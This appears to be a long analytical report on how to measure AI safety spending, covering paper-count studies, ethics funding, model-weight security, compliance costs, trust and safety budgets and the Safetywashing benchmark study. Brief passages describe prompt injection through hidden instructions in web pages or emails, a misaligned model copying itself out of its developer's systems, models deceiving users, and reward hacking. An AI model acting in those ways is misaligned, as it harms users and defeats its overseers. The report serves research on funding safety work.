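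Roytburg and Miller provide the most direct test of widening the definition. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model check the matches. The safety keywords included "reward hacking" (earning a high score without doing the intended task) and "loss of control". Papers that matched only safety keywords made up 2.8% of the collection. Adding papers that matched both kinds raised the share to 3.4%, and adding those that matched only ethics keywords raised it to 6.3%.

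Including ethics more than doubles the field in this sample, but that result depends heavily on the choice of conferences. The two main ethics conferences contributed 1,473 papers, potentially half of the 2,959 in the ethics group, while the only specialist safety conference contributed 130. Ethics would probably look smaller in a sample of general machine learning conferences.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* uses a sample of 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract. The safety class covers frontier AI and misalignment, while ethics and fairness form a separate class, as do truthfulness and reliability. Safety accounts for 4.2% of all the papers, and its share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

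*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the broader definitions. It examined generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, and classed 12.5% of them as research on "safety and reliability", which includes how products behave after release. OpenAI's o3-mini model helped identify these papers.

| Study | Papers searched | What counts | Papers counted | Share |
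|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI articles in English, 2018–2023 | Robustness, alignment, bias, explainability | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 from twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | Safety keywords only | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| | | Safety only, plus mixed | 3,483 | 3.4% |
| | | Safety, mixed and ethics | 6,442 | 6.3% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 55,794 from three conferences, 2019–2026 | Frontier safety and misalignment | 2,328 | 4.2% |
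| Strauss and colleagues | 9,439 on generative AI, 2020 to March 2025 | Safety and reliability, before and after release | 1,178 | 12.5% |

ETO has one of the wider definitions in the table but the smallest share, because its denominator is so large. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, ETO's corpus holds more than two million, including many applied papers that would never appear at a top conference. Within ETO's data, the share also varies with whose papers are counted. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports 5% for American authors in 2017–2021. Someone who quotes "only 2% of AI research is about safety" as evidence of neglect is using a broad definition of safety and a very broad definition of AI research.

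Absolute counts vary even more than shares. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 known safety papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Anthropic's Claude models to select those clearly about AI safety, which left close to 4,000. ETO's count of 45,000 is eleven times as large, though the years don't match exactly. The citation method finds the literature that one community reads, and will miss people who work on similar problems without citing it.

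### Why a share of papers isn't a share of money

It is tempting to take a share of papers and multiply it by the world's AI research budget. That works only if a safety paper costs as much as any other AI paper. Let p be the share of papers that are about safety, and k the average cost of a safety paper divided by the average cost of other papers. The share of money is then

m = pk / (pk + 1 − p)

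If p is 2%, then m is 2% when k is 1, 0.4% when k is one fifth, and 9% when k is five. Both one fifth and five are plausible, because a philosophical essay on fairness needs one salary for a few months, while an experiment on a large model may need a team and a lot of compute. None of the studies that count papers measures k.

Paper counts and grant records can give very different results. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* also searched the papers' front matter and acknowledgments. Of the roughly 2,300 safety papers, only about 600 had a confirmed link to a safety organisation or funder on its list. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, Open Philanthropy, appears in the acknowledgments of 120, or about 5% of the safety papers. Yet it accounts for 72% of the 2025 grants in Manifund's list. Missed links and the difference in periods can't explain most of the gap. University salaries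 and general research grants pay for many of the papers, while Coefficient's money also pays for training, policy work and institutions. These produce few conference papers, and the database contains only 26 on policy and governance.

The count also depends on how co-authored papers are credited. Strauss and colleagues' sample shrank by about two fifths when they credited each institution only with its share of a paper's authors. Under that method, a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half an OpenAI paper. Companies can also do research without publishing it. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, which classified the titles of company publications, warns that even an accurate publication share has a doubtful connection to the quantity people care about.

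Paper counts still show what researchers study and how quickly a topic is growing, provided the classifier stays the same. They also give a rough idea of how much relevant work is missing from the grant records.

### Partial credit for shared methods

An analyst can count a fraction of ethics work, rather than all or none of it, because its methods also help against catastrophic risk. An auditor who learns to test a hiring system for bias might later test a more dangerous system for deception. McAleese does something similar with people in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, guessing what fraction of the staff at broader organisations work on AI safety. Counting work for its methods is different, though, because the person doing it may have no interest in catastrophic risk.

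The best evidence on shared methods comes from *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). It compares 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of them gathered from 35 laboratories and other authors. The samples are nearly equal in size because of how the researchers built them, so they don't show the relative size of the fields. One of the two researchers labelled each paper's risks and remedies from its title and abstract.

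They found that AI ethics and AI safety research overlap. Both fields try to learn human values and preferences, study misuse, and use interpretability, which is the study of how a model reaches its outputs. Ethics researchers have used autoencoders, a tool for finding patterns inside a model, to look for bias, and safety researchers use them to identify the concepts a model has learned. Both fields develop ways to assess risk, which ethics papers more often call audits and safety papers more often call safety cases.

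But the overlap is weakest where ethics research is concentrated. Fairness, justice and inclusive design form the largest group of remedies in the ethics papers, while safety papers contain little work on understanding or reducing bias. Participatory methods, which involve affected people in a system's design, are common in ethics and almost absent from safety. Even when the two fields use the same tools, their purposes often differ. Ethics researchers mostly want explanations so that someone can hold a system's owners accountable after it fails, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

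The weight should therefore depend on the method:

- **Interpretability** has a good claim to partial credit, since a better tool for finding one hidden pattern may help to find another. Safety funders already pay for a lot of it, however, so the extra contribution from ethics budgets may be modest.
- **Audits** transfer less directly. A bias audit compares outcomes between groups of people, while a test for catastrophic risk tries to draw out a dangerous ability that the model may be hiding. What carries over is mainly institutional: rules on access, independence and publication.
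- **Incident reporting** depends on whether small failures share causes with large ones. Tech Policy Press proposes an AI version of aviation's confidential database of near misses, with common categories for root causes. It would help with catastrophic risk if people reported cases of models evading oversight, and much less if nearly all the reports concerned biased decisions.

Co-authorship gives another reason for caution. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, after excluding authors with a single paper. This is consistent with methods rarely moving between the fields, though researchers can borrow ideas without writing papers together. And 51% of the remaining authors had used vocabulary from both fields across their work, so the fields may be less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests.

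The middle position may add little to the total. Suppose a hypothetical $100 million of ethics funding includes $10 million for interpretability at a weight of 0.5, $20 million for audits at 0.25 and $10 million for incident reporting at 0.25. The other $60 million goes to fairness and labour studies at a weight of zero. The total would rise by $12.5 million, an average weight of 0.125. That is still more generous than Greg Lewis's weighting of pandemic spending. To use a matching definition, the pandemic total would also have to credit ordinary disease laboratories for methods that transfer to pandemic work.

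A different argument would justify higher weights. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask, without answering, whether present-day bias and a future loss of control could be points on one continuum, in which people gradually lose power and agency to AI systems. If so, work on misinformation or automated management might reduce catastrophic risk directly, whatever methods it uses. But the category would then be hard to limit, because newspapers, courts and election monitors also help a society keep control of its institutions.

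### How much money ethics could add

Including AI ethics could have almost doubled the total for AI safety spending in 2017. In January of that year, Omidyar Network, the Knight Foundation, the investor Reid Hoffman and others launched a $27 million fund for the ethics and governance of AI. Assuming an even spread over three years, the fund would have provided $9 million a year, compared with the $10.5 million that the Centre for Effective Altruism forecast for all AI safety spending in 2017.

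In 2019 the US National Science Foundation and Amazon began a joint programme on fairness in AI, worth $20 million over three years, or about $7 million a year. Other public money is harder to separate. A British programme announced in 2022 offered £117 million (about $150 million) for doctoral training in AI, and "responsible and trustworthy AI" was one of seven priority areas. If that area received a seventh of the money over four years, it would add about $5 million a year.

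American foundations have since made much larger promises. Ten of them committed more than $200 million to public-interest work on AI in November 2023. In October 2025 a group of ten, including several of the same foundations, launched Humanity AI with $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year if they pay it evenly. Spreading the 2023 commitment over four years would add $50 million a year, but some grants may count towards both promises. Neither promise is purely for ethics; Humanity AI's themes, for example, include education, culture and security.

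A reasonable range for spending on AI ethics and present-day harms in 2026 is $100–200 million. The upper end allows for both foundation pledges and some public programmes. Adding the full amount to the $1.2–1.85 billion of AI safety grants would lower the comparison ratio by 5–14%. At the average weight in the invented budget, it would add only $12.5–25 million. Some money for present-day harms may already be in the safety total, since the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" grants also cover AI's effects on young people.

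Paper counts would suggest a far larger figure. Roytburg and Miller found slightly more ethics papers than safety papers, so if each paper cost the same, including ethics would double the total, adding over $1 billion. No known set of grant programmes comes near that amount. University salaries and general research budgets probably cover much of the difference, but they also fund most safety papers, and the grant total excludes that funding too. An analyst who adds this funding for ethics research should also add it for safety research.

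## Security, legal compliance, and trust and safety teams

Companies also spend on securing AI systems, complying with laws about them, and dealing with abuse of their products. Little of this work appears in grant records or conference papers, and one company's budget for it can be larger than all AI safety grants combined. Whether it belongs in the AI safety total depends on which of two tests an analyst applies.

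A narrow count uses the purpose test, which includes an item if its main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk. The effect test includes any item that reduces catastrophic risk, whatever its main aim. The effect test is not very useful without fractional inclusion weights, because almost any security product might help a little, and a yes-or-no version would count the full price of every one.

| Work | Purpose test | Effect test | Size |
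|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding AI models against theft | Mostly fails | Passes if the protection is strong | Tens of billions of dollars for the most secure facilities |
| Defending products that contain AI | Fails | Small effect | $2.8 billion of sales in 2026 |
| Selling security tools that use AI | Fails | Some effect on cyberattacks | Up to $51 billion of sales in 2026 |
| Legal duties aimed at severe risk | Passes | Small effect beyond existing practice | Around €1 million per model |
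| General product and data duties | Fails | Close to none | $484 million a year for one set of Californian rules |
| Trust and safety on social platforms | Fails | Small effect | $2 billion a year at TikTok |
| Blocking dangerous requests to chatbots | Often passes | Passes | Unknown |

### Protecting model weights

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model, so security staff restrict access to them, vet employees, look for intruders and check hardware for tampering. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, says that if the weights were stolen, the developer would lose technology that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build, and the thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. In the worst case, that version would help someone make a biological weapon or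 attack a power grid.

The commercial loss is reason enough for a company to buy some protection, but probably not the best protection available. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, an American research institute, graded protection on five levels. It warned that if AI kept improving quickly, adequate security would take far more investment than companies seemed likely to make. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo gives two reasons for the shortfall. First, companies bear only a fraction of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Second, a company that spends heavily on security while its competitors don't will fall behind them.

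Level 2 security stops professional attackers looking for an easy target, but not criminal syndicates or dishonest employees. Level 5 should withstand the most capable states. In a later report on protecting research ideas, RAND noted that the measures for the lower levels closely resemble good industry practice, which most leading developers may already follow. By contrast, few companies would buy the kind of protection described in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) to guard a trade secret, since it draws on American government rules for classified facilities and for shielding equipment whose stray signals a spy could pick up.

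Nearly all spending on securing model weights therefore fails the purpose test. The lower security levels protect intellectual property, and even Nevo's proposal for a government programme is justified mainly by national security. Under the effect test, the top levels count heavily because they protect against the thieves most able to use a stolen model. The lower levels count less, although they stop some criminals.

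The top security levels could also cost more than everything else in the field. Nevo estimates that full-scale Level 5 facilities would need tens of billions of dollars, though much of that would presumably pay for chips, buildings and power that an ordinary data centre needs too. The relevant figure is the incremental cost, meaning the extra cost of the safer option over what the buyer would have bought anyway. If, hypothetically, security features made up a tenth of a $30 billion project, the incremental cost would be $3 billion, still more than all the AI safety grants that funders expect to make in 2026.

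Very little of this money belongs in a total for 2026, because the facilities are mostly still proposals. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that the data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand attacks by advanced states. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that existing technology is good enough to build Level 5 sites for running trained models, but that their limited connections and fixed software would make them impractical for most customers. IAPS adds that security features are cheaper to include from the outset, so if developers refit their data centres later, they will spend more for the same protection and the field will look better funded than if they had acted early.

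Securing model weights also has limits. It does nothing about models whose developers publish the weights. It may also let governments use AI in highly sensitive national security work that they would otherwise consider too exposed. *AI Security Priorities* describes this as a benefit, but it could also create new risks. On the other hand, controls that stop a thief from copying a model would also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself outside the developer's systems. Strong weight security should therefore have a high effect weight, but one below 1.

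### Defending AI products, and defending with AI

Businesses that use AI buy defences for their own systems. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, forecast in August that they would spend $2.8 billion on "securing AI" in 2026 and $4.8 billion in 2027. The products control which AI tools employees can use, filter what goes into and out of a model, and limit what an AI agent can reach. One threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email for an AI agent to read and follow. Gartner expects more than half of successful attacks on agents by 2029 to exploit prompt injection or weak access controls.

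Customers buy these products to protect their data and keep their projects running, so the spending fails the purpose test. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) explains why companies need little encouragement to spend this money. When an accident would hurt a company's own customers, market pressure and the threat of lawsuits both give it good reason to take care. Market pressure is much weaker when the accident would be a catastrophe for people outside the transaction. Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance for such catastrophes, but the distinction does not depend on that policy.

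This spending has some effect on catastrophic risk. An attacker who hijacks an agent with access to a water system could do much more damage than one who hijacks a shopping assistant, and software that records what agents do might reveal a model that is disobeying its instructions. Counting 5% of the spending, which is a guess, would add $142 million to the 2026 total. A more careful estimate would require knowing what customers are buying, but almost half of Gartner's $2.8 billion is in a category called "other".

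Security tools that use AI are a much larger business. They protect ordinary computers and networks, whether or not those contain AI, for instance by spotting unusual activity. In a May forecast of all AI spending, Gartner (2026) put "AI cybersecurity" at $25.9 billion in 2025 and $51.3 billion in 2026. The forecast doesn't define the category, but it is eighteen times as large as the market for securing AI, so most of it is presumably AI-based security software.

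This spending fails the purpose test too, since companies have always bought security software to prevent theft and disruption. But it might block one of the main routes to catastrophe. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* warns that AI models with remarkable hacking abilities have left the United States little time to fix weaknesses in its defences, and argues that AI can help defenders if they coordinate and act quickly.

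Each 1% of the $51.3 billion of AI cybersecurity spending that is counted as AI safety spending adds $513 million, almost as much as the $566 million of AI safety grants recorded for 2025. Counting all of it would lower the ratio of pandemic spending to AI safety spending in 2026 from between 70 and 108 to about 2.5, assuming that pandemic spending stayed at its 2024 level of $130 billion. Counting 1% or 2% seems more reasonable, because most of these products stop everyday fraud and data theft, but there is little evidence for any particular percentage.

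### Legal duties aimed at severe risk

Compliance staff interpret the law, arrange the tests it requires, keep records and report incidents. Their work can prevent a catastrophe if it leads a company to find or fix a danger it would otherwise have missed. Companies have an ordinary business reason to pay for this work, because they face penalties if they don't comply.

Only a few laws focus on severe risks. The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A voluntary code gives developers one way to comply. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most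 advanced models.

California's SB 53 has imposed similar duties since January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Its most extensive duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments of models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent.

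Estimates of what such duties cost are surprisingly low. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) costed the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, which were stricter than the alternatives under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it assumed:

- five extra staff for three months of internal testing, at San Francisco salaries: €362,500
- testing by outside evaluators: €101,162
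- documentation and a quality management system: €360,000

The Future Society's estimate comes to about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build the model. It assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute would lengthen internal testing by a third and raise the cost of outside testing. At 10²⁶ operations, the estimate rises to about €1.4 million, but that is only 0.07% of a much larger investment. The estimate excludes tests that developers already did voluntarily.

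The Future Society wanted strict rules, so it had a reason to show that they were cheap. But Rinehart (2025), an opponent of regulation, also arrived at a modest figure in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. Rinehart asked several language models to read New York's RAISE Act, then a bill with similar aims, and estimate the work involved. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At an assumed $200 an hour, the first year would cost a company $214,000 to $562,000. Asking language models is a weak method, and the estimate is also out of date because later changes, described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, brought the law closer to California's.

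If twenty developers each released three models a year and spent €1.4 million on compliance for each one, the total would be €84 million, a small addition to the $1.2–1.85 billion of grants in 2026. Governments add a little more. California's Department of Justice, for example, expected to need about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants under SB 53. Neither estimate includes the larger cost of having to delay a release or build new safeguards when a test finds something dangerous.

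The purpose test is awkward to apply to compliance work because California's legislators want to prevent catastrophes, while a company's lawyers may only want to avoid a fine of up to $1 million per violation. It makes more sense to use the aim of whoever requires the spending. Otherwise almost none of this work would pass, even under a law written entirely to prevent mass deaths.

The effect test is less favourable. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviews American state bills up to June 2026, finds that the more demanding bills failed while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Even SB 53's supporters told legislators that it required little of large companies compared with what they already did voluntarily. If so, much of the testing would have happened without the law. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, countered that a law removes the financial incentive to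 abandon a voluntary safety plan. That benefit could be important when competition is fierce, but there is no obvious way to value it in money.

### General product and data duties

Most compliance spending concerns ordinary products and personal data. An AI system that screens job applicants may need documentation, human oversight and checks for bias, which would do little to prevent a pandemic or a loss of control. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. The Future Society's estimate is higher in euros but much lower as a percentage (0.07–1.34%), because a frontier model costs much more to build than a typical business system. Many of these costs will also come after 2026, because the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later, according to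 the compliance website aiauditseu.pages.dev.

California's rules on automated decisions, cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments show how large this category can get. The state's privacy regulator estimated that the rules would cost businesses $4.835 billion over ten years, down from $9.725 billion before it narrowed them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations*, 2025). The final estimate averages $484 million a year, close to the total of AI safety grants recorded for 2025. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, quoted an earlier official estimate of $3.5 billion for the first full year.

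These rules fail both tests. They aim to protect consumers, and many of the audits would be the same if the business used no AI. An analyst who counts "AI compliance" as a single item could therefore add hundreds of millions of dollars to the safety total without adding any work on catastrophic risk.

### Trust and safety

Trust and safety staff review posts, remove fake accounts and scams, protect children and investigate covert political campaigns. A social platform's most plausible link to catastrophe is political, since a hostile state could use such campaigns to weaken a country's institutions. Platforms have strong commercial reasons to do this work anyway. Bickert (2021), writing as Meta's vice president of content policy, made that case for the company in *Helping People Have Safe Experiences Is Best for Our Business*.

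A TikTok executive told the Bangkok Post that the company spends $2 billion a year on trust and safety (Leesa-nguansuk, *TikTok touts $2bn of online safety and trust measures*, July 2025). TikTok's Korean office gave the same figure in December (Asia Business Daily, *TikTok Invests 2.8 Trillion Won Annually in Trust and Safety*, 2025).

That one budget is 3.5 times the $566 million of AI safety grants recorded for 2025. It is also above the top of the range for 2026. Holding pandemic spending at $130 billion, the ratio for 2025 is

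$130,000m / $566m ≈ 230

without TikTok, and

$130,000m / ($566m + $2,000m) ≈ 51

with it. Nothing about the world's defences against AI catastrophe differs between the two calculations.

Meta's figures are probably larger but harder to use. Facebook's *Our Progress Addressing Challenges and Innovating Responsibly* (2021) said the company had invested more than $13 billion in safety and security since 2016, or roughly $2.7 billion a year. Meta's later page *Preventing Election Interference* raises the total to more than $20 billion. In October 2024 a Meta official told Canadian MPs that it was more than $50 billion, according to the parliamentary record on openparliament.ca (2024). If the 2021 and 2024 figures are both right, Meta spent another $37 billion in three years, or about $12 billion a year. Yet it gave a headcount of about 40,000 both times. The official may have misspoken or used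 a wider definition.

Wagner (2021), in *Facebook says it has spent $13 billion on safety and security efforts*, reported that Facebook's headcount of 40,000 included outside contractors who moderate content. Facebook released its figures just after the Wall Street Journal had run a series of critical stories about the company, so it had good reason to count generously. McAleese estimated that the whole AI safety field had about 1,100 people in 2025, so including Facebook's 40,000 would make the field look more than thirty times larger.

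Companies also don't say how much of this work concerns AI. TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos as AI-generated and is testing ways to detect accounts that exist mainly to post AI spam, according to Khusoko (2026). It also removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, but fake accounts don't necessarily involve AI. Protection that uses AI is also easily confused with protection from AI. Facebook credited its AI with helping to block three billion fake accounts in six months of 2021, which made the platform safer but did nothing for the safety of AI systems.

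If a tenth of TikTok's budget dealt with AI-made content, that would be $200 million a year, as much as the upper estimate for all grants on AI ethics and present-day harms. The share relevant to catastrophe would be much smaller, since most of the work is labelling videos and removing spam. An analyst could count more of the budget as AI safety spending because TikTok's recommendation system is itself AI, so any harm from what it promotes is a harm from AI. That argument fits a definition of safety that covers present-day harms, but it makes little difference under the effect test for catastrophic risk.

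Trust and safety work at a company that develops chatbots can count as AI safety spending. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The staff who run filters against such requests work directly on a catastrophic risk, and their work passes both tests. But the same department may also deal with stolen credit cards and sexual images, and at least one developer leaves its misuse filters out of the safety share it publishes. A useful budget would separate the work by the harm it prevents rather than by department.

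### What market forecasts measure

Forecasts for "AI safety" or "AI governance" products give a convenient single figure for the whole world, but they measure sales or investment in companies. Neither has a fixed relation to how much safer AI becomes.

Sales figures depend heavily on which products the forecaster counts. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026), published in February, forecast $492 million in spending on AI governance in 2026. Gartner's August forecast for AI governance platforms in the same year was $275 million, 44% less. The February figure may cover a wider range of products, or Gartner may have revised its estimate.

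Sales of AI governance platforms would be a poor guide to safety even if the figures were accurate. These platforms keep an inventory of a company's AI systems, collect evidence for regulators and enforce internal policies. Gartner expects sales to grow because more countries will regulate AI, each in its own way. A company that has to document one system for ten regulators instead of one may buy more software, though the system is no safer. Gartner also projects that good governance software could cut regulatory compliance costs by 20%, so a spending total based on those costs would shrink as the software improved.

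In a Gartner survey of 360 organisations, those with governance platforms were 3.4 times as likely to report highly effective AI governance, which is some evidence that the products help. But well-run organisations may be more likely to buy the software. Effective governance in an ordinary business also mostly means avoiding fines, leaks and embarrassing mistakes.

New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026) counts the money that AI safety companies raised by selling shares: $369 million in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first five months of 2026. These figures don't show that investors put more into AI safety in 2025 than grant-makers did, because a company may take years to spend what it raises, and some of the money goes on sales staff and advertising.

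The choice of companies matters even more. LMArena, which ranks AI models largely by asking users which answers they prefer, raised $150 million of the 2026 total. Excluding it cuts the total by a third, to $289 million. Goodfire, which raised the same amount, works on interpretability, and some of its research would easily qualify for a count of AI safety grants if a charity did it. To apply the purpose test, an analyst would have to judge whether Goodfire mainly wants to prevent catastrophes or sell a product. Under the effect test, the analyst could count much of Goodfire's research, but should use its annual research spending rather than the $150 million it raised.

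Adding investment to sales can also count the same activity twice. Suppose a start-up raises $30 million, spends $10 million of it building a monitoring tool, and then sells $10 million of subscriptions. An analyst who adds the investment and the sales gets $40 million, although the start-up has spent only $10 million on the tool. If the analyst also includes the customers' security budgets, the $10 million of subscriptions is counted again, bringing the total to $50 million.

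## How to divide research that improves both safety and capability

An AI developer can usually separate its spending on lawyers and security staff from its spending on research. Dividing the research itself is harder because legitimate safety research can also advance capability, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. This overlap is common, and it is especially clear in training on human feedback, interpretability, and testing for dangerous abilities.

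### What each kind of work does for safety and for the product

In training on human feedback, people compare several of a model's answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices, then adjusts the first model so that its answers score well with the second. This can teach a model to follow instructions and to refuse to help with a weapon. It also turns a program that only continues text into an assistant that people will pay for.

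The method is part of a training stage called reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that this stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. Spending on chips for this stage therefore pays for both kinds of teaching.

People disagree about how much of this training is about safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arguments on each side. Supporters of alignment research distinguish what a model can do from how easily people can direct it (sometimes called its "aimability"), and say that safety depends on the second. Sceptics reply that people prefer intelligent answers, so training a model to satisfy people's preferences amounts to training it to be more intelligent. Both sides seem right about part of the work. Refusing to explain how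 to make a nerve agent is a matter of direction, while writing a better summary is mostly skill, and a typical batch of feedback probably contains examples of each.

Interpretability might let researchers detect that a model is deceiving its users when its answers don't reveal it. The same tools could help an engineer find out why a model keeps making a particular coding mistake, and understanding how models work could suggest better ways to build them. Investors in the interpretability company Goodfire presumably expect products as well as safety. How much of the work serves safety depends on who uses the results and for what, which a funder may not know when paying for the research.

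Developers also test whether their models have dangerous abilities. A preliminary safety framework from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives the example of helping someone without technical expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon. Testing improves safety only when the developer acts on the result, for instance by adding a safeguard or delaying the release. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, recommends making clear who is accountable for decisions based on the results. It also recommends keeping the people who assess a model separate from the people who develop it.

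Safety test results are also useful to the development team. A developer who learns that a model can't carry out a long cyberattack also learns something about its ability to do long programming tasks. But thorough safety testing costs more than a product team would need to spend. *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds* explains that it is hard to show from a few examples that a model can't do something. A convincing case would need tasks covering many kinds of attack, whereas a product team mostly wants to know what the model can do. Much of the cost of thorough testing therefore seems attributable to safety, even though the results have commercial uses.

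### Four rules for the inclusion weight

An analyst can set the inclusion weight for a project like these in at least four ways:

- Main purpose: this is the purpose test, with a weight of 1 if the main declared aim is safety and 0 otherwise.
- Exclusion: the weight is 0 if the project also makes AI systems more capable, however much it does for safety. Only safety work without that side effect gets a weight of 1.
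- Fractional split: the weight is the share of the project that serves safety, by some measure such as staff time.
- Additional funding: the weight is (c − c₀) / c, where c is the project's cost and c₀ is what the funder would have spent without the safety aim.

To see how much these rules can differ, suppose that an AI company finds that its chatbot gave a tester useful advice on making a toxin. The company spends $20 million on a new round of human feedback, with the main declared aim of making the chatbot refuse such requests. Dangerous requests make up 40% of the training examples. The company adds ordinary questions as the other 60% so that the chatbot doesn't start refusing harmless requests, but they also make it better at everyday work. Without the safety aim, the company would have spent $15 million on ordinary examples alone.

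Suppose also that the rest of the field consists of $10 million in grants that everyone agrees to count as safety spending, and that spending in the comparison field is $900 million.

| Rule (invented figures) | Weight | Counted from the project | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | 1 | $20m | $30m | 30 |
| Exclusion | 0 | $0 | $10m | 90 |
| Fractional split | 0.4 | $8m | $18m | 50 |
| Additional funding | 0.25 | $5m | $15m | 60 |

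One project moves the ratio by a factor of three, and nobody has disputed a single fact about it.

Some of the disagreement between the methods comes from how the company draws up its accounts. Suppose it ran the work on dangerous requests as a separate $8 million project, and teaching the chatbot to refuse didn't also make it more capable. The main purpose, exclusion and fractional split methods would then all count $8 million as safety spending. The additional funding method would still count $5 million, because the company would still have spent $15 million without the safety aim.

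Classifying a project by its main purpose is the easiest rule to apply, since an analyst only has to read what the funder wrote. It is also the most prone to error, because changing one sentence in the project's plan would change whether the whole $20 million counts as safety spending.

Excluding research that also improves capability from safety spending reflects a reasonable worry. If safety research also speeds up the arrival of dangerous models, its net effect could be small or even harmful, and a weight between 0 and 1 can't represent harm. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. Committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research works makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless safety research also advances capability. But exclusion treats a tiny commercial benefit the same as a huge one.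 Taken literally, it would give no credit to a test that prevented a disastrous release if the development team also learned something from the result.

A fractional split seems fairest, but the result depends on what the analyst divides. The 40% in the example is a share of training examples. If the dangerous requests needed expert reviewers and cost three times as much per example as the ordinary ones, they would account for two thirds of the cost, and the amount counted as safety spending would rise from $8 million to $13.3 million. Splitting by staff time or compute could give different amounts.

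Economists have a standard way to divide a joint cost, called the Shapley value. It averages what an aim adds to the cost when it is counted first and when it is counted second. Suppose that a project serving both safety and a product costs $20 million, and that it would have cost $10 million for safety alone or $15 million for the product alone. Safety adds $10 million if counted first and $5 million if counted second, so its share is $7.5 million. The product adds $15 million if counted first and $10 million if counted second, so its share is $12.5 million, and the two shares add up to the full $20 million. The method is consistent, but it requires two hypothetical budgets, one for each aim on its own.

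The additional-funding rule needs only one hypothetical budget, c₀, but usually only the company knows it, and the company may want to look generous. The Future Society's estimate of compliance costs came close to this rule, because it left out voluntary tests. If customers began to demand chatbots that reliably refuse dangerous requests, the company might spend the whole $20 million for commercial reasons. The amount counted would then fall to zero, even though the chatbot would be just as safe. The rule is therefore suitable for measuring what society pays for safety beyond what the market provides, but not for measuring how much safety work is going on.

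### The *Safetywashing* study

In July 2024, Ren and colleagues tried to replace this kind of argument with measurement. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as progress on safety. To find where it could happen, they checked whether generally more capable models also scored higher on the benchmarks (standard tests) researchers use to measure safety.

Their method had three steps:

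1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that its scores had the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis, a technique that finds the direction in which a set of scores varies most, to combine the twelve scores into one capability score per model. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation between the models.
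3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated, and −100% that one is the reverse of the other.

They repeated the last step with training compute in place of the capability score, for the 21 chat models whose compute they could find or estimate. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

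| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
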